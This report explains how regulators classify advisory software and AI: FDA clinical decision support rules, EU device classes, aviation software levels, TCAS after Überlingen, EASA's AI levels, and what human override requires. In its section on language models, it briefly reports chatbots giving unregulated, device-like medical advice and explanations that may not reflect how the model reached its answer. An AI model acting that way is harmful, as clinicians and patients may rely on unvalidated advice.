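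The recommendation criterion limits who the advice is for and what form it takes. Software for patients or their families still counts as a device, although the FDA does not enforce the rules for some of it. Software for professionals may offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but must not replace or direct their judgment. The FDA therefore treats software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" as failing this criterion, with an exception it added in 2026.

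### What independent review requires

To meet the independent review criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker state the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. The maker should list the inputs, explain how to obtain them and say how good the data must be. The maker should also describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should show information about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the record.

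One of the FDA's examples meets this standard easily. The software compares a kidney patient's record with practice guidelines and lists the treatment options. It identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's data match the conditions for each option, and flags missing data. A doctor with the guidelines open can repeat every step.

In another example, a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the clinicians have enough time and training. The maker describes the product's purpose, users, patients and outputs. However, clinicians cannot tell which parts of the record the model uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA concludes that they cannot review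 the basis for the recommendation, so the software is a device.

The FDA treats software that advises on urgent decisions as a device, however well the maker explains the basis for the advice, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review that basis. The agency adds that automation bias increases under time pressure, because the user cannot adequately consider other information. The clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Software that detects sepsis or stroke from the patient's record and alerts staff is therefore a device. The AI Clinician, the research prototype that recommends doses for sepsis patients, would almost certainly be one too.

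The FDA's guidance includes two cardiovascular examples that differ only in how far ahead the software predicts. The first function estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone linked to heart strain. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for it. If the same function predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the agency will oversee. The FDA lists both examples under the recommendation criterion without explaining the difference, but time pressure is the obvious reason. A doctor can respond to a high long-term risk by ordering more tests and discussing treatment at the next visit, but may have to decide what to do about a 24-hour warning before anyone can check it.

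The boundary between the two is unclear. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in a law blog post, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, that the FDA has not said how long the prediction period must be. Other examples clarify this only a little. The agency accepts estimates of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not a prediction of death in hospital that uses near real-time measurements to guide immediate care.

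The prediction period is also an imperfect guide to how much time the clinician has. A family doctor may have only a few minutes during an appointment to consider a long-term risk score, while a hospital team might have several hours to check a 24-hour warning. The defence standard discussed earlier deals more directly with whether the operator has time to act.

### Can a summary show whether one recommendation is right?

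A description of a model's method and training data helps a clinician decide whether to use the model at all, but is little help in judging whether a particular recommendation is correct. Suppose a model predicts long-term cardiovascular risk for 1,000 patients and is badly wrong for 50 of them. Because the description is the same for every patient, a doctor who reads it carefully may learn to expect about 50 bad predictions, but can't tell from it which patients received them.

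Information about the individual patient is more useful. If the screen lists the inputs, the doctor may notice that the record gives the wrong smoking history or leaves out a recent illness. Clinicians are often well placed to find such errors. But if the inputs are right and the model has learned a wrong relationship between them, the doctor can't see that from the list. If the software used a written rule instead, the doctor could follow the calculation and disagree with a step.

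The FDA seems to recognise part of this problem, since it criticised the mammogram software for not showing the key variables. A maker could display the variables that most raised or lowered the score, so that the doctor could check whether they make clinical sense. But the doctor could still miss a wrong score when the variables look sensible, because the doctor has no independent way to know how much each one should count.

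Another of the FDA's examples is software that compares the daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease with those of people of similar age, background and disease severity. A heart-risk model could make a similar comparison using outcomes, which would give doctors a better way to check its predictions. If the model predicts an 18% risk but only 6% of 200 similar patients had a heart attack or stroke, the doctor has a reason to question the prediction. This check works least well for unusual patients, who have few close matches and for whom the model may also be least reliable.

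A maker can meet the statutory test without showing that clinicians find errors, because the test is whether the software is *intended* to enable independent review. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Even a usability test might measure whether users understand the screen rather than whether they catch wrong advice, which is a question for experiments on automation bias. The 2017 draft was stricter because it required that clinicians be able to reach the same recommendation without the software. Clinicians who could do that could probably judge the recommendation. But no model whose value lies in finding what clinicians miss could have met the 2017 test.

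### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, and on 29 January deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from the description of the recommendation criterion. The table compares the current version with its predecessor, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
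| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails the recommendation criterion | The FDA will not enforce in several examples |
| Time-critical advice | Fails the recommendation and independent review criteria | The FDA explains the problem under independent review, though its examples of urgent advice still fail both |
| Automation bias | Under the recommendation criterion; single outputs and urgency make it worse | Under independent review; urgency makes it worse |
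| Description of the algorithm | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user |

Moving time pressure to the independent review criterion makes little practical difference, because software has to meet all four criteria and urgent advice already failed that criterion in 2022. The change for single recommendations matters more, but law firms describe it differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that software with a single recommendation can now count as non-device software. Gonzalez and Newberger read the guidance as leaving such software a device that the FDA has chosen not to regulate. The wording supports their reading, which matters to a maker because the FDA could later decide to regulate the software.

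The case for the change is partly legal. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions with no clear basis in the statute and held back useful products. The clinical argument is that if only one antibiotic suits a patient, software that must offer a list has to add drugs the patient should not take. Cooley also questions the evidence behind the FDA's concern about automation bias, noting that the agency still cites only one article, from a 2004 aerospace conference.

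Gonzalez and Newberger object that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. They agree that the agency was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. They also ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

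The condition that only one option be clinically appropriate is hard to apply to machine learning software. In one of the FDA's examples, software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the software itself estimates how probable they are. If it wrongly dismisses the correct diagnosis, the doctor sees only a wrong one, with no alternative to prompt a second thought. In 2022 the FDA warned that people were more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. The 2026 guidance drops that warning without offering evidence against it.

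### Informing, driving and making a decision

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a different way of sorting medical software in 2014. It asks how much the software's information contributes to the decision:

- Software *informs* clinical management if it supplies or organises information that will not trigger action immediately or soon.
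- Software *drives* clinical management if clinicians use it to guide the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients according to urgency.
- Software *treats or diagnoses* if clinicians use its output to act immediately or soon, or if it provides the treatment itself.

The last group includes advice. Software can in effect make the decision even when a person carries it out.

The forum combines this role with the patient's situation. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* describes the version in the FDA's 2019 draft. A condition is critical if an accurate or timely diagnosis is necessary to avoid death, long-term disability or a serious decline in health. It is serious if accurate diagnosis or timely treatment is vital to avoid an unnecessary procedure, such as a biopsy. Mild seasonal allergies, for example, are non-serious.

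The FDA later dropped the distinction between software that drives care and software that informs it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). In a webinar that October, FDA staff confirmed that the final guidance did not use the IMDRF categories to interpret the law, and said that commenters on the draft had wanted a better explanation of how the categories applied. As a result, the US exemption does not directly account for how serious the patient's condition is. Software that lists cancer drugs can qualify if the decision is not urgent, even though a bad choice could kill the patient.

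### How Europe classifies the same advice

European regulators take a broader view of what counts as a device than the FDA does. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) describes *Snitem*, a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on French prescribing software. The court held that a function is a medical device if it uses patient data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA lists drug interaction and allergy alerts as examples of software that can be exempt. A drug interaction alert could therefore reach American doctors without device review but need regulatory assessment in Europe. Software that only stores, transmits or searches for information is generally not a device in either place.

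If software counts as a medical device, Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation sets its class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Makers of software in class IIa or above need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. Makers of most class I devices can declare conformity themselves.

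Rule 11 classifies software by how much harm a decision could do, and the chance that a clinician will reject bad advice does not lower the class. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group gives that chance some weight in its software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025. The guidance includes an illustrative table that links the IMDRF categories to European classes. In the version below, each IMDRF category, with IV the highest, is followed by its European class in brackets.

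| Patient's situation | Informs | Drives | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II (IIa) | III (IIb) | IV (III) |
| Serious | I (IIa) | II (IIa) | III (IIb) |
| Non-serious | I (IIa) | I (IIa) | II (IIa) |

Under a literal reading of Rule 11, a machine learning system that recommends drug doses for patients in septic shock belongs in class III, because a wrong dose could kill. The table also puts it in class III if clinicians act on the recommendation immediately, since the patient's situation is critical. The class falls to IIb if the maker can argue that the software only guides the next treatment, and to IIa if the maker can argue that it only informs clinicians. The defence standard has a similar gap between its wording and its matrix. In both cases, the maker benefits from describing the advice as less influential than it may turn out to be. The lowest European class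 in the table still requires outside assessment, whereas American software that qualifies for the exemption requires none.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes that the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no specific requirement for human oversight, though its general safety rules might imply that clinicians must be able to override the software. The EU AI Act does specifically require human oversight.

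The European rules may become less strict. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would rewrite Rule 11 and allow more software into the lower risk classes. The European Parliament and the Council must adopt the proposal before it can take effect, and they can amend it first.

### Language models outside device regulation

A large language model can give advice similar to a regulated product's without being a medical device, because device law depends on what the maker intends the product to do. Thorogood and colleagues explain that regulators in the United States infer that intention from labelling, advertising and other statements, and from the circumstances in which the maker distributes the product. A company can state that its general-purpose chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment and still let doctors and patients ask it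 medical questions. In *Snitem*, the European court considered what the software did. That approach could make such a disclaimer less effective, but the case concerned software made for prescribing.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 a range of clinical scenarios, including emergencies, and compared the answers with the FDA's criteria for medical devices. Both models readily produced advice of the kind that would make software a device, although the FDA had authorised neither for decision support. The experiment did not measure harm to patients, and newer models have replaced both systems. It shows that a general-purpose product can give device-like advice without any change in how its maker describes it.

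ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. It pointed out that clinicians and patients use these chatbots even though they are not regulated as medical devices.

The four criteria would be difficult to apply even if a company marketed a chatbot to doctors. The FDA judges a function by the kind of output it is meant to produce, but a chatbot can list treatment options in reply to one question and recommend a single drug in reply to the next. The urgency also depends on what the user asks. A doctor could more easily review an answer independently when the model quotes a clinical guideline, because the doctor can look it up. If the model only explains its reasoning, the doctor has less to check, since the explanation comes from the same model and may not reflect how it reached the answer.

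## How is advice to pilots and air traffic controllers certified?

Aviation authorities grade software by the harm its failure could do, and they have no lighter category for software that only advises. They rate a failure as less severe if the crew would notice it and cope with it, and the software then needs less checking. This approach works poorly when wrong advice looks right, or when pilots have to act on it within seconds. Regulators in Europe and the United States are now extending the scheme to advisory systems that use machine learning, starting with the less critical functions.

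### Grading a function by its failure

Engineers working on a large airliner list the aircraft's functions, ask how each could fail, and grade every failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The grade limits how often the failure may occur and sets the assurance level of the software, from A to E. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists the objectives that developers must meet at each level.

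| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
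| Minor | Slightly higher workload, inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The largest drop in required verification is between Levels C and D. At Level C, developers must check the detailed design and source code and show that their tests ran every statement. At Level D, they test the software against its high-level requirements, but the standard doesn't require them to verify the detailed design or source code.

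Engineers can also lower the assurance level required of a component by adding an independent one that does the same job or monitors it. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw question in *ML meets aerospace* whether this works for learned components. Nobody has shown that two such components fail independently, or that the aircraft can reliably identify which one is performing badly.

Assessors can take the crew's response into account when they grade the severity of a failure. They may assume that the crew takes the expected corrective action, provided that something alerts them, they have enough time, and the action needs no exceptional skill. A failure that would be Hazardous with no response may then count as Major. Chemical companies give similar credit for an operator's response to an alarm but, unlike them, aviation assessors put no number on the crew's reliability.

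### Why misleading information can be worse than none

FAA guidance on cockpit displays classifies wrong attitude information on both pilots' main displays as Catastrophic, but classifies losing both displays as less severe if the standby instrument still works. This is because pilots flying in cloud know when the artificial horizon goes dark and turn to the standby, but if it shows level wings while the aircraft is banking, they may trust it and fly into the ground.

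The same pattern appears in ADIMA, a research system from the University of Stuttgart that identifies which lamps a worker has connected to an aircraft's electronics and reports the worn ones. If ADIMA reports a good lamp as broken, Luettig and colleagues grade the failure as Minor, because a mechanic only replaces the lamp early. If it reports a broken lamp as good, they grade the failure as Major, because the lamp stays dark while the system treats it as lit. For emergency lighting, they grade a failure to detect any lamps as Hazardous. They grade mistaking another device for a lamp as Catastrophic, because sending power to that device could start a fire.

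Errors in advice are especially hard to notice because a wrong altitude, like a wrong drug dose, usually looks like any other recommendation. An assessor who wants to count the pilot as a safeguard therefore needs to ask what would reveal the error, as well as whether the pilot is free to reject the advice.

### How TCAS produces its advice

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) warns pilots about nearby aircraft and recommends a climb or descent to avoid them. On most aircraft it is not connected to the flight controls, so a pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre. TCAS is therefore an advisory system, but airlines train their pilots to follow its recommendations at once.

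TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio about once a second. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the reply carries the other aircraft's altitude. The software estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. For instance, two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 800 knots have 36 seconds left. The actual formula includes a correction for aircraft that converge slowly, and the software also checks how far apart the two aircraft will be vertically.

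At cruising altitude, the crew hears a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before closest approach, which helps them look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory, the instruction to manoeuvre, comes at about 35 seconds. The software chooses this instruction by projecting the flight path twice, once for a climb and once for a descent, assuming the pilot starts to respond after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, with a preference for one in which the aircraft do not cross altitudes. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft several hundred feet apart.

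If both aircraft carry TCAS, their units coordinate over the transponder link. When one unit selects a climb, it sends a message that restricts the other to passing below. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

Manufacturers generally develop TCAS software to Level B, the level for Hazardous failures, because a wrong advisory could steer an aircraft into a collision it would otherwise have avoided. Losing TCAS altogether is much less serious, and airlines may usually fly for several days with it out of service. The American defence standard would probably be similarly strict, since TCAS advisories require immediate action.

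### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet of Bashkirian Airlines and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone line and the visual collision warning on his screen.

About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, its TCAS issued a climb advisory, and the Boeing's issued a descend advisory. The Boeing crew complied. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the climb advisory, but the crew kept descending, and the controller, who could not see either advisory, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft were descending when they collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

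German investigators concluded in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew had continued to descend against the advisory. They also blamed international procedures, which left pilots free to use their best judgment, and the Tupolev's operations manual, which put the controller's instructions ahead of TCAS. Seventeen months before the collision, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of an advisory to climb, and about 100 people were injured.

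Since November 2003, International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures have required pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller has given a conflicting instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

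Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.1, which became mandatory across Europe by the end of 2015, is better at detecting when one aircraft is not following its advisory and reversing the other aircraft's advisory. It also replaces the spoken phrase "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some crews had misunderstood the old phrase and manoeuvred the wrong way.

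### When the right to override is a hazard

An ICAO performance standard shows how much depends on obedience. It requires collision avoidance logic to reduce collisions, over a standard set of simulated encounters, to no more than these proportions of the number expected without it:

| The other aircraft | Collisions remaining |
|---|---|
| Has no collision avoidance system | 18% |
| Has one, and its pilot follows it | 4% |
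| Has one, but its pilot does not respond | 32% |

These figures are limits for simulations, not measured accident rates. The standard allows nearly twice as many collisions with an aircraft whose pilot ignores TCAS as with an aircraft that doesn't have it. When both aircraft have TCAS, each depends on the other's manoeuvre. If one unit has committed to a climb but its pilot flies level or descends, the other unit may be restricted to the wrong direction.

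Pilots' measured compliance with TCAS advisories has been poor. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in the *Lincoln Laboratory Journal*, reported how pilots in the Boston area responded to climb advisories. Only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as the software's designers assumed. Another 63% manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% went the opposite way. These figures predate version 7.1 and come from one region, so they are a weak guide to present behaviour. But compliance is still a concern in Europe, where the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL and the airlines' association IATA have published guidance on using recorded flight data to check it.

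Some of the pilots who went the wrong way had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need the advisory. They may often have been right, since many advisories involve aircraft that were about to level off safely. But pilots can't easily tell which advisories are necessary, and they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Those who have experienced several unnecessary advisories might also be less likely to follow the next one.

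The larger danger with TCAS is that pilots will reject good advice, whereas for most advisory systems an assessor wants to know whether people will reject bad advice. The pilot has less information than the software about the other aircraft's path, seconds to decide, and no way of knowing what the other crew will do. The right to override therefore adds a failure mode that the software alone would not have. Removing that right would also be unsafe, because a pilot may need to refuse an advisory to avoid terrain or a stall. Airbus offers an autopilot mode that flies the advisory while the pilot monitors it, which removes much of the delay and hesitation but makes the function automatic.

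Assurance for this kind of advice has to come mainly from the software. A learned replacement for TCAS would therefore need evidence close to what an automatic system needs. This is one reason researchers have studied neural networks for ACAS Xu, a newer collision avoidance system for drones.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how the person and the system share the work. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes four broad levels, from 0 to 3. Its earlier guidance divides Levels 1 to 3 further. In outline:

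| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Main additional objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Nothing directly | Not part of the Level 1 and 2 guidance |
| 1A Augmentation | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Decides and acts | Safety assessment, data quality, assurance of the learning process |
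| 1B Assistance | Helps the user choose what to do | Decides and acts | Explanations that the user can understand in time |
| 2A Cooperation | Carries out assigned tasks, including automatic actions | Directs and monitors, with full authority | A clear division of tasks |
| 2B Collaboration | Decides and acts towards a shared goal | Supervises and can take over | A shared picture of the situation and ways to resolve disagreement |
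| 3A Advanced automation | Decides and acts, and alerts a person if needed | Intervenes on an alert | In draft |
| 3B Advanced automation | Decides and acts | Does not intervene | In draft |

EASA distinguishes assistance (Level 1) from teaming (Level 2) by who carries out the decision. A tool that finds two aircraft on converging paths would be advisory only at Level 1, where it highlights them on the controller's screen (1A) or also suggests a turn (1B). At Level 2A, it would transmit the turn once the controller accepts it, and at Level 2B it would resolve routine conflicts itself while the controller supervises.

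Most of the technical objectives apply at every level. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes what EASA calls learning assurance, which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and works on new inputs. Developers must define data quality requirements, test on independent data and put a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform on cases it has not seen. They must also show that the model behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as it did in training.

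The human-centred objectives vary more. Both Level 1 and Level 2 systems need explanations for users as well as for engineers. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* slides show that some ethics objectives begin at Level 1 and others at Level 2. These objectives cover subjects such as loss of skills, unfair bias and data privacy. EASA was moving over-reliance on the system to the human factors objectives.

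The AI level is separate from the assurance level, and an assessor needs both. TCAS contains no machine learning, but a learned version would fit level 1B because the pilot decides and acts. Software that suggests a slightly more economical route would also fit 1B. The two systems place very different demands on the pilot, but only the assurance level, which depends on how severe their failures would be, distinguishes them.

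EASA's 2026 paper states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, which is a much higher standard than having an opportunity to intervene. If staff rely on the output without that check, the tool must be qualified.

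EASA will initially refuse learned components at Levels A and B, and it accepts only models trained offline on labelled examples. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers cannot claim a lower assurance level for a learned component just because it is a small part of a larger system. EASA would therefore not yet accept a learned version of TCAS at Level B.

### Rules still in preparation

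EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and set general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

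The delay may matter less now that the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to systems built into products from August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

EASA sets out what it expects from early applicants in concept papers. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds Level 3 and extends the guidance to symbolic AI and to reinforcement learning, the method behind the AI Clinician.

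Industry is writing a joint technical standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds a separate process for learned components to the existing processes for systems, software and hardware. Developers define what the component must do and where it will operate, prepare the data, train and verify the model, then confirm that the component maintains its performance once installed on the aircraft. The working group had scheduled the first edition for mid-2026, so applicants may need to check whether it is available. The first edition covers only Levels C and D because the group could not agree on guidance for A and B.

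Both regulators have reservations about the standard. EASA was worried that it would arrive too late for the new rules, and it wants the standard to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft. The FAA, which regulates aviation in the United States, objects that the draft concentrates on how developers work and says too little about the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six properties of that model, and then prove that the installed system meets them:

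- Precision: how closely the outputs match the expected answers in the data.
- Behaviour: what the model does inside its intended operating conditions, and what it does outside them.
- Expected error: a statistical measure of error in use.
- Confidence: a statistical assessment of how good a calculated output is.
- Sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- Data completeness: whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

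The FAA's concern seems reasonable for advisory systems, because a carefully documented process can still produce a model that gives bad advice in some situations, and the pilot sees only the advice.

### The Recommended Cruise Level function

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. It settles new questions through issue papers, in which the agency and an applicant agree on the evidence that will show compliance. One early project is Recommended Cruise Level, a pilot advisory tool from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. The tool suggests the best altitude using a small neural network, which replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power.

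Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, explain that the function is at Level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results for accuracy and reliability. The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several types of equipment. Such an agreement settles what evidence will count but does not by itself approve a product.

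The requirements did not become any looser because the network was only part of a larger piece of software. The pilot's presence therefore counted only in setting the grade, and the developers had to meet every requirement at that grade.

Level D seems sensible here, but the paper's reason, that pilots can reject the advice, is incomplete. Pilots can also reject a TCAS advisory, and that software is at Level B. A more convincing reason is that other safeguards help prevent a bad cruise level from causing an accident. The crew normally has minutes to consider a change of altitude, the aircraft's performance data show the highest level it can safely reach, and a controller must clear the change, so a poor suggestion will usually only waste fuel.

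The cruise level function is also unusually easy to check, because its network replaces an existing algorithm that developers can presumably run to get the right answer for as many test cases as they like. Few machine learning advisers have such a reference. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, is designed to help crews organise information and compare options during a decision. Its maker told AVweb that the pilot remains the decision-maker. This is also true of the cruise level function, but FOR-DEC AI would be harder to test. No algorithm can supply the correct answer to an open-ended decision in flight, so testers would have to rely on expert judgment.

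### What happened when ADIMA went through the process

ADIMA, the lamp identification system, gives advice only in its maintenance reports. When the aircraft's electronics start up, it identifies each lamp and assigns it a task without any crew member seeing this happen. Luettig and colleagues used ADIMA to test EASA's second concept paper and classified the system as Level 3B.

Many of EASA's objectives did not apply to ADIMA, because EASA had written them for systems that support people and ADIMA does not interact with the flight crew. The team therefore set aside all the human factors objectives and most of those on explanation and ethics. This shows a gap in the guidance for automation that pilots don't interact with, but it doesn't show that the objectives are unsuitable for advisory systems. The team judged the guidance a valid step for systems that help pilots and explain their suggestions.

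ADIMA's technical results are more relevant to machine learning advisers. ADIMA measures the voltage across a lamp at several currents, and a neural network identifies the lamp's colour from the resulting curve. The team trained and validated the network on 1,600 curves, with 20 measurements from each of 20 lamps in each of four colours. The network made no errors on these data, but it classified every motor and every empty socket as a lamp, usually with a confidence score close to 100%. It classified artificially aged lamps correctly 83.3% of the time.

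The team therefore added a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses each curve into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds a curve less accurately when the curve is unlike those it was trained on. If xᵢ is a measured voltage and x̂ᵢ the rebuilt one, the average of (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² therefore indicates how unfamiliar the device is. This average was at most 0.00006 for intact lamps, but reached 0.1 for unknown devices and exceeded 10 for empty sockets. ADIMA rejects a device with a high value before the classifier's answer can cause harm.

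The check missed an error during temperature tests. The team found that they had included a different type of green lamp, whose curve looked like a blue lamp's. The autoencoder accepted it, and the classifier classified it as blue. An advisory system could make the same kind of mistake if an unusual case resembled a common one in every measurement the system receives, and a person who saw only those measurements would be no more likely to notice.

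Luettig and colleagues also applied Overarching Properties, a framework developed by a working group with NASA and the FAA. Under this framework, developers must argue that they specified the right behaviour, that the system delivers it, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. Applying it exposed several weaknesses that were less clear from the list of objectives. For example, the team could not prove that they had identified all the relevant operating conditions and had no accepted measure of how much test data was enough.

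### A lighter route for low-criticality systems

Some researchers think existing standards are already adequate for learned systems that can do little harm. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that a Level D system can meet all the current objectives if its developers follow certain rules during training. This is possible because the standard treats Level D software largely as a black box, so developers don't have to trace requirements to particular lines of code or, in a neural network, to particular weights.

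The main advantage of this route is that companies can gain experience without waiting for ED-324, and regulators can see real evidence before they write rules for more critical functions. The route also matches the FAA's published roadmap, which recommends starting with Level D advisory functions.

One problem is that the lighter requirements leave out evidence that is particularly important for a learned model. Seven of the EASA objectives that the ADIMA team could not meet, including the quantified limit on errors with new data, do not apply at Level D. Leaving out this limit may be acceptable for a cabin light, but for an adviser it would help to show how often the pilot will need to catch a mistake.

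The other problem is that success at Level D is weak evidence that a system could meet the requirements of the next levels up. Test coverage checks, which begin at Level C, reveal almost nothing about a neural network because nearly every calculation runs on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Developers moving up from Level D would therefore need new kinds of evidence that the usual additional checks do not supply.

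### Advice to air traffic controllers

Controllers may eventually use more advice from machine learning than pilots do, but research has concentrated on aircraft. In the survey by Luettig and colleagues, air traffic management made up 4% of the AI applications, against 39% for flight management and operation. Waller lists two uses on the ground, which are detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft and managing the flow of traffic. EASA's planned rules would cover both uses, since the terms of reference for the work include the regulations on air traffic services and controllers' licences.

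EASA's concept papers have used examples from EUROCONTROL, including a model that predicts how fast aircraft will climb or descend and a tool that helps controllers space aircraft on final approach. Misleading advice from the spacing tool can be more dangerous than no advice. The controller would notice if the marker behind a landing aircraft were missing and would use the standard distance, but a marker half a mile too close would look normal, and the following aircraft could fly into turbulence from the one ahead.

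Ground systems have their own software standard, ED-109A, with a similar set of assurance levels. Assigning a level to software that advises controllers is harder in one respect, because the controller can override a suggestion but the pilot acts on it. The pilot normally follows the controller's instruction without knowing that software was involved or what data it used. If the controller accepts a bad suggestion, the pilot may catch an obvious error, such as a descent towards high ground. For a conflict with another aircraft, the next safeguard is usually TCAS, which may activate only about half a minute before the aircraft would meet.

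## What must a human override achieve to reduce risk?

A human override prevents harm only when the operator rejects advice that would have caused it. To do that, the operator must notice the error, have information that the system lacks, and have the time, competence and authority to refuse. Operators often miss errors in the same difficult cases where the system makes them, so assessors who multiply the system's average failure rate by the operator's can badly overestimate the protection. The EU AI Act will require several of these conditions for high-risk systems, but it does not require anyone to measure how often operators catch bad advice.

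### Five conditions for an override

Suppose a learned adviser recommends too high a dose of a vasopressor, and a nurse sets the pump by hand. The right to override protects the patient only if the nurse:

1. notices that the dose is wrong;
2. has information that the system lacks, or some other independent way to judge the case;
3. has time to check and act;
4. is competent to choose something better;
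5. has the authority to refuse.

A tenfold overdose may stand out, but a dose that is 40% too high probably won't. Missing advice is even harder to notice. If the software fails to flag a patient who is getting worse, nothing appears on the screen for the nurse to reject.

A nurse at the bedside may see fluid loss that the hospital cannot record electronically, as in the AI Clinician example. A doctor who reviews the same recommendation from another building sees only the electronic record, the same information the software has. A faulty sensor can mislead both the software and the nurse. Some errors also cannot be seen in any single case. If a model recommends slightly low doses for one group of patients, each dose may look reasonable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends further oversight in which developers look for patterns across many cases.

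An operator may not have time to check advice because the emergency is fast, as when TCAS warns of a midair collision, or because there is too much advice. A nurse who receives 60 recommendations in a shift and takes two minutes to check each one would need two hours to check them all, and may not have that time.

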